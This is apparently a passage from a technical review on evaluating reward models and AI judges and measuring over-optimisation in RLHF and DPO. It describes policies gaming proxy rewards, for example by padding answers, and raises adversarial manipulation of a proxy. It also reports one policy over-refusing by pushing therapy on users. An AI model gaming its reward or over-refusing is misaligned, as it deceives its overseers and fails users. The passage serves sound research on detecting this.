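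Chang and colleagues measured how often people, GPT-5 and a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-5 agreed with one another. People checked 200 sets of instructions for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict on 83% of the sets. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% and with people on 80.5%. Its agreement with people would have been about 77% if its disagreements with GPT-5 had been unrelated to GPT-5's disagreements with people.

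Those percentages mean that the small judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19 of the 200 sets, correcting seven of GPT-5's mistakes and adding 12 new ones. If it had disagreed at random, it would have corrected about three of GPT-5's 34 mistakes. The most likely explanation is that both models struggled with the same borderline cases, where disagreeing with GPT-5 does little harm, although 200 sets is a small sample.

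Policies trained against this judge improved by more than ten points on the researchers' test, and the gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results. The researchers had to add a separate reward for keeping the instructions to a normal length. Without it, the instructions grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference versions, and the judge's scores rose as they got longer.

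Using several judges as teachers removes fewer errors than one might hope. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies tended to fail on the same computer-use records, and a majority vote of the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. For OS-Shepherd, they kept only the records on which the judges agreed, which removes many doubtful labels. But when all the judges mistake a failed attempt for a success, the record stays in the training data and the proxy learns the wrong label.

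## Testing a proxy before training against it

The surest way to test a proxy is to train a policy against it and ask people whether the outputs improved. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine reward models and called the process "exceedingly expensive". A developer with dozens of candidate proxies, or saved versions of one proxy, needs cheaper tests that predict the results of training.

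### Accuracy on fixed responses

Most cheap tests measure a proxy's accuracy on responses that somebody has already judged.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six categories, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the proxy passes if it scores the good one highest. The last column gives the scores of the top-ranked model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model described earlier.

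| Category | Prompts | The good response | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | 81.2% |

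On RewardBench 2, a proxy typically passes a prompt by scoring the one correct response above three incorrect ones. Guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on a test with two responses. A proxy that wins 73% of its pairwise comparisons would pass 39% of these prompts if its mistakes were unrelated (0.73³), and 73% if they all fell on the same prompts. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

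The "ties" category covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The proxy should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a gap larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise a policy could gain more by always answering "red" than by avoiding mistakes.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and 32 responses to each from a single model. The researchers dropped most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The proxy therefore has to find the correct responses among many similar ones, as it would in training, and the errors are the model's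 own rather than planted by researchers.

The best reward model agreed with only 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of AI judges with 68.6%. Each vote comes from one person, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

### What happened when the reward models trained policies

To find out which scores predict training results, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, each with a different reward model. The chat model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model ranked highest became the "chosen" response, and another picked at random from the same ranking became the "rejected" one.

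The researchers then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without giving either a numerical reward. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but the policy's own change in log-probability takes the place of the reward:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The best policy's rating was 38 points above the starting model's, so users would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained against the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters.

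The best predictor of the final ratings was accuracy on individual human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness on any kind of prompt. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chat models in the right overall order barely predicted the ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

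The correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one's correlation is probably partly due to chance. All the training responses came from the starting model, so the policy had little chance to produce outputs that a reward model overrates.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but could mislead, because policies could turn out much worse when the reward model came from a different model family. A developer therefore cannot rely only on a public ranking to choose a reward model.

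### Mistakes among the best outputs

Accuracy counts every ranking mistake equally, but mistakes about the top-ranked responses matter more in optimisation. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a prompt, and a proxy ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrongly, so it is 98% accurate, but best-of-100 returns the worst response. A second proxy ranks the top 50 correctly and shuffles the bottom 50 at random. It is only about 88% accurate, but best-of-100 returns the best response.

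Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much this matters. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and then trained a policy against each one. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the gain from training on the proxy as a fraction of the gain from training on the gold model.

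Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that share for best-of-n, but only 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

The researchers then built new test pairs from responses of different quality. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs matched a middling response with a poor one. For reinforcement learning, which moved the policy further, they matched a high-ranking response with a middling one. The proxy's agreement with the gold standard matters most on outputs similar in quality to those the policy will eventually write. With a fixed labelling budget, judging more responses per prompt also helped, even though it meant using fewer prompts.

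### Choosing test responses that predict over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, first measured how well proxies held up under optimisation and then looked for a cheap test that would have predicted it. They worked on maths, where the correct answer serves as an undisputed gold standard. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the researchers applied best-of-n with increasing n. One curve shows how accuracy improves when the gold standard picks the solution, and another shows the same for the proxy's picks. Both are plotted against the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of over-optimisation, γ, is

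γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold-standard curve

If the gold standard's picks gain 10 points on average and the proxy's picks gain 6, γ is 0.4. The name is a little misleading, because γ measures any shortfall from the gold standard. A proxy that picked at random would have a γ of 1, even though its results would never decline.

Across 14 public reward models, γ strongly predicted best-of-64 results. It also accounted for more than 70% of the variation in reinforcement learning results (r² > 0.7). But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores for each reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 small test sets, all drawn from the same 500 problems, to see which gave the reward models scores that matched their γ.

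| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before feedback training | 0.03 |
| One, written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, from GPT-4o in different styles | Three, from GPT-4o in different styles | 0.41 |
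| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's maths section, and it predicts almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass based on length or style alone. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions, they still differed considerably in length from GPT-4's incorrect ones, and the r² was only 0.18. The lengths became similar when the incorrect solutions also came from randomly chosen models.

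The fifth row follows the design of *RM-Bench* (2024), which reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains on maths and code. Kim and colleagues found this design less useful than drawing solutions from many models, probably because three versions of one solution contain much the same reasoning. They recommend making correct and incorrect responses look alike, using several of each, and taking them from a range of models.

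They also warn against designing a test solely to match γ. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of reinforcement learning, while the best design for predicting those results exceeded 0.83. These figures come from at most ten reward models, so the difference may be chance, but there is a plausible reason for it. The strict scoring rule, under which every correct solution must beat every incorrect one, suits best-of-n, which needs only the top response. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the responses, which the average over all pairs reflects better.

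The same recipe, applied to nine reward models, predicted best-of-16 results on code better than existing benchmarks did. On safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, but the r² was not significant, and GPT-4o-mini made the final judgements. The researchers did not test the recipe on a task such as story writing, where people may disagree about which responses are correct.

### Scores that are too close together

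A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose it scores gibberish 0 and every readable story between 0.90 and 0.91, with better stories slightly higher. A policy that writes only readable stories gets advantages of a few thousandths. Under the approximation given earlier, each training step barely changes the policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through the *reward variance*, the variance of the proxy's scores across the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

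constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the proxy's score and the gold standard's, no matter how accurate the proxy is.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong public reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on its labels, varying how many training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. A sixth proxy kept the gold standard's ranking but squeezed the scores together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them. The table omits two of the five trained proxies, whose training data fell between that of the other three.

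| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the gold standard's score faster than training on the gold standard itself. Across the six proxies, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, but the deliberately squeezed proxy lowers that figure. Razin and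 colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance speeds up training toward whatever the proxy rewards. When the researchers trained for longer, the gold standard's score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained against it made the largest gains on its score but not on the gold standard's. The best of the four depended on the policy, because a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's poorly.

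The main experiment used the RLOO algorithm, which does not adjust for the spread of the scores. GRPO, another common algorithm, divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. Low variance may therefore affect GRPO less, although magnifying small differences between scores also magnifies the errors in them. Low variance does no harm in best-of-n, where only the order of the responses matters.

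In the table, the proxy that never saw the policy's responses had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five trained proxies but the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with this pattern worked poorly for training policies. Wen and colleagues, however, saw no consistent benefit from testing on responses written by the policy's starting model. Their ten reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so a model that was better on one set of responses was probably better on all of them. Proxies trained on different data can differ in more ways, so it is safer to test on the policy's own responses.

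### More accurate judges, worse policies

The largest reversal so far comes from creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied AI judges that read two stories and say which is better. Their data came from Reddit, where people post stories in response to a shared prompt and readers vote on them. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,000 pairs to predict which story had more votes. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. This model became the gold reward model and relabelled nearly 22,000 further pairs for training smaller judges.

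The smaller judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained two kinds at each size:

- "Answer-only" judges output just A or B. They learned by imitating the gold reward model's verdicts.
- "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. They learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when the verdict matched the gold reward model's.

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the thinking judges were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the verdicts, except for pairs where the verdicts from the two orders cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold reward model compared the policy's stories with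 those from other runs and other stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

Policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of the eight settings that the researchers could match.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
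| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means that the gold reward model would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average against 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating under its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460. Its rating under the gold reward model fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

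A related experiment compared saved versions of a single 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. Its accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version, so choosing the judge by accuracy would have meant choosing the worse of the two.

Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

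The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final verdict may have left the thinking judges with reasoning that worked on human stories but failed on the policy's stories. Liu and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. Of their two small reasoning judges, only the one that was taught the gold standard's reasoning trained good policies.

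The gold reward model is another weak point. It was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether its scores still match readers' judgements of stories that a policy has optimised. It is also an answer-only Qwen model, so it may share preferences unrelated to quality with the answer-only judges. In a small follow-up, a larger Qwen model compared the best stories from each kind of training and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). That is too few comparisons to confirm the advantage or rule it out, and the new judge was also a Qwen model that answered without reasoning.

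Each policy setting had only one training run, and the intervals in the table come from resampling the comparisons, so they do not include variation between training runs. Highly rated stories could also be very similar to each other. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories began with the same line.

The main result is that a judge's accuracy on human stories did not predict how highly the gold reward model scored the policies trained with that judge. It is still unknown whether readers would have preferred those policies.

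### An order of tests

The tests make most sense in order of cost, so that a bad proxy fails before the expensive ones.

| Test | What it requires | What a pass permits one to say |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the same kind of task | Existing labels | The proxy can recognise good responses written by other models |
| Spread of scores on the policy's own responses | No labels | Training will receive a usable signal, whether or not it points the right way |
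| Agreement with the gold standard on those responses | Several hundred judgements or more | The proxy points the right way at the start of training |
| Best-of-n | A few hundred further judgements | The proxy withstands light optimisation |
| Trial training run | Computing time and regular judgements | The proxy improved this policy for this many steps |

The proxy's score in its weakest relevant benchmark category matters more than its average score. For the agreement test, the developer needs several responses to each prompt, including some that the proxy scores very highly. The correlation between proxy and expert advantages, which Ye and Benton use, is a suitable measure of agreement. Having several people rate each response costs more, but it also provides data for forecasting how much optimisation will help.

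Best-of-n requires few gold-standard judgements because only the proxy's top picks need to be judged. The policy might write 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the proxy would score all 6,400. The developer then needs at most 400 gold-standard judgements to assess the proxy's picks at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. If quality falls between 16 and 64 while the proxy's score rises, the proxy is already failing at about 3 nats. If quality keeps rising, the proxy may still fail in reinforcement learning, which can find responses that the starting policy would almost never write. With only 100 prompts, small declines will also go unnoticed.

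A trial run should use the policy the developer intends to train and continue well past the first improvement. When trained against Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps. A 100-step trial would have missed the decline in both larger policies, and even a full-length trial with a smaller policy would have shown little sign of it.

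## Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Human evaluation can show whether a policy got better or worse between two points in training. Tracing the whole rise and fall in quality costs much more, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly and each needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing people with a large, fixed reward model. It provided the preference labels and scored the results, so the researchers could evaluate as many outputs as they liked at every stage.

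### The procedure

The measurement takes six steps:

1. Choose a strong reward model as the gold reward model, and leave its weights unchanged throughout.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train a proxy reward model on these labels, keeping some pairs back to measure its loss.
4. Optimise against the proxy alone, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
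5. At regular intervals, score the optimised outputs with both models and calculate the KL divergence from the starting policy.
6. Shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, put the two on a common scale, and plot both against the square root of the KL divergence.

The gold scores in step 5 are only for measurement. A researcher who uses them to adjust the run is also optimising against the gold model, and no longer has an independent check.

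For best-of-n, one pool of responses is enough to compute every point on the curve. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. The proxy scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the gold model scores them 0, 2, 3 and 1, so the proxy ranks the first three correctly but scores the last far too high. Best-of-2 picks the response with the higher proxy score from each of the six possible pairs. It picks the response the proxy scored 4 in three pairs, the one scored 3 in two and the one scored 2 in one, so the average gold score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 6, or 1.83. The other rows are calculated the same way.

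| n | KL in nats | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The gold score peaks at n = 2 while the proxy's score keeps rising. In a pool of N responses, the response that the proxy ranks k-th from the bottom is its top choice in a fraction C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) of all samples of size n, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging over every possible sample gives a much steadier estimate than drawing a few samples at random.

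The square root in step 6 makes the early part of the curve roughly straight, because a small change to the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. Bai and colleagues, who trained Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, suggested this explanation after finding that reward rose almost linearly with √KL for much of training. Gao and colleagues write d for √KL.

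### The two fitted curves

The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept 10% of them for validation. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out two smaller ones that did little better than chance. The policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate human-written answers. Reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments.

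As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas described the average gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Broadly, a governs the early gains and b governs how quickly they fade.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve they fitted to those results then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a close fit, because researchers can usually find some formula that fits results they already have. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was easier to pass, because the researchers chose that formula after seeing complete runs. When they fitted it to the early part of each run, it also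 predicted the later part.

The reinforcement learning formula also cannot be right at the start, where it gives the curve an infinite slope. The researchers tried alternatives, but these either predicted later results worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which rises roughly linearly with d.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

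| n | Answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score falls and then recovers. The gold model also scores the pothole above the riddle's usual answer, the sponge, so a person would not always prefer the answer with the higher gold score.

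### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d. The peak is at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. The peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b·d

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so the peak is a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. At n = 60,000 the gain would fall to 1.16. It would reach zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

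This curve is so flat near its peak that n = 120 already achieves 95% of the maximum gain. A researcher with noisy measurements may therefore not be able to tell whether the peak is at n = 500 or n = 5,000, though the choice would make little difference to quality.

The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it falls at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. Raising b by 10%, to 0.44, moves the peak to 13 nats, while lowering b to 0.2 moves it to about 3,000 nats. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, a forecast that closely fits the early scores of a run can still be far off about where the peak falls.

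Secondary accounts often misstate the reinforcement learning formula, so the original paper is the safer source. The formula takes the logarithm of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Using the logarithm of the KL divergence instead effectively doubles b, because log KL is twice log d. At a = 1 and b = 0.2, that mistake would move the predicted peak from 3,000 nats to 20. The paper also has an error in a caption, which gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score when it is actually the distance at which the maximum occurs.

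### What changes the curve

With larger proxies, the policy could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of a for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxies grew. A lower b means that the gold score peaks at a higher value and after more optimisation. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the highest gold score attainable with a proxy of a given size.

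More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but the constants followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for the shortage. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

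The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this. The idea does not conflict with the finding that accuracy is a poor guide when proxies differ in kind, because all their proxies had the same architecture, learned from the same gold model and gave a single score.

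Increasing the policy's size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, though the result was similar with a much larger proxy.

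Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n because each update starts from the last one. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the divergence and doubles d. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher gold score.

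In runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size, a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. Surprisingly, the penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It therefore acted like early stopping, halting the policy at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

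Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already limits how far the policy can move in one update. This limit applied in every run and slows the growth of KL divergence, so the experiment measures only what an explicit penalty adds to PPO.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

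The regressional effect comes from the random error described earlier. With variances V_q for quality and V_e for error, both independent and normally distributed, the general formula is

expected quality = average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

With V_q = 1 and V_e = 0.5, the fraction is two-thirds, so a response that scores three points above the proxy's average is, on average, two points better than a typical response. Because the fraction is always positive, error of this kind cannot make quality fall, however strongly the policy is optimised. The formula also holds approximately for non-normal error that stays within a narrow range.

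The gold scores did fall, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for real proxies. The errors may occasionally be enormous. Suppose one response in a thousand triggers a bug that adds ten points regardless of quality, and the proxy is otherwise perfect. Best-of-100 avoids the bug 90% of the time, and its choices average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Best-of-10,000 has about ten faulty responses to choose from and almost always picks the best of them, which averages only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

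*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A KL penalty does not reliably protect against them, because a policy can raise its average score by giving a little probability to one extreme response. Moving 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-billion response increases the KL divergence by only about 0.15 nats. If the proxy gives that response a score of 1,000, the policy's average rises by about ten points while 99% of its outputs are unchanged.

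Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect, in which the policy moves outside the range of the proxy's training data and the relation between score and quality breaks down. The lengthening answers described earlier are an example. On this reading, b measures how fast the relation breaks down, and larger proxies are more robust because their b is lower. The regressional effect appears early in the curve, as the difference between a and the slope of the proxy's score. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run should therefore reduce the extremal effect but not the regressional one.

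The causal effect occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative, so selecting for length yields longer answers without improving them. In these experiments, this effect would look much like the regressional one.

An adversarial effect arises when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

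The link between the effects and the constants a and b is an interpretation. The constants were chosen to fit the gold scores, not to separate causes, and many combinations of errors could produce the same curve. Researchers have to read the outputs to find out why quality is falling.

### Scoring with a held-out reward model

A gold-model experiment is a simulation, but a developer with real human comparisons may want to know whether a particular run is over-optimising. Bai and colleagues devised a check that needs no further labels. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The *train* model supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, while the *test* model only scored the resulting policies. Because the two models' scores have different zero points, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses before comparing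 the scores.

The train and test models gave the policy very similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the train model's scores began to exceed the test model's, because the policy had learned to exploit peculiarities of the train model that the test model did not share.

The researchers repeated the experiment with seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually did poorly when the largest reward model scored them, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies are more robust.

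The check can miss errors that the proxy and gold models share. Both learned from the same kinds of responses, judged by the same pool of crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers usually preferred longer answers, both halves of the data would contain that pattern and both models would reward padding. The two scores would then rise together while the answers got worse. A widening gap between the scores is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the outputs are still improving.

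Splitting the data also gives each reward model half as many comparisons to train on, so the train model is probably easier to exploit than one trained on all the data. A developer who uses the split to choose a stopping point and then trains the final reward model on the full dataset may stop a little too early.

Bai and colleagues also compared the policy's scores with those of the responses in the comparison data. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the policy's scores had reached the upper end of the range in the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, the scores were still well within the range. The policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness, which a single average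 score would have hidden. This comparison needs only separate scores for each kind of prompt, not a gold model or a second reward model.

### The same curves without a reward model

DPO and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rises and then falls under these methods too. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. For each method, they tried seven values of β, the constant that controls how far the policy may move. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries, and the resulting win rates replaced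 the gold score.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With looser limits on divergence, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though no comparison had yet been repeated. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

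Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support the view that win rates rise and then fall as √KL grows, but they cannot show which of the two formulas is right for DPO.

The decline arises because, in the DPO loss given earlier, the policy's own change in log-probability acts as an implicit reward, and the comparisons constrain only the differences in this reward between the responses they contain. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, with opposite preferences, and none involving the third. If the starting policy gave the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest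 whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that splits 50:50 between them therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and the third response 98%. Training can therefore move probability to responses that nobody has compared, and in a small artificial environment all three methods did so.

Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relation to the win rate, so it did not help find the best policy. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline.

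Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels but evaluated with GPT-4, so theirs is not a true gold-model experiment. In Gao and colleagues' work, the gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so any decline must come from what the proxy failed to learn. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, part of the decline could come from the policies learning human preferences that GPT-4 does not share, although this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because win rates rose first.

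### What later experiments confirm and change

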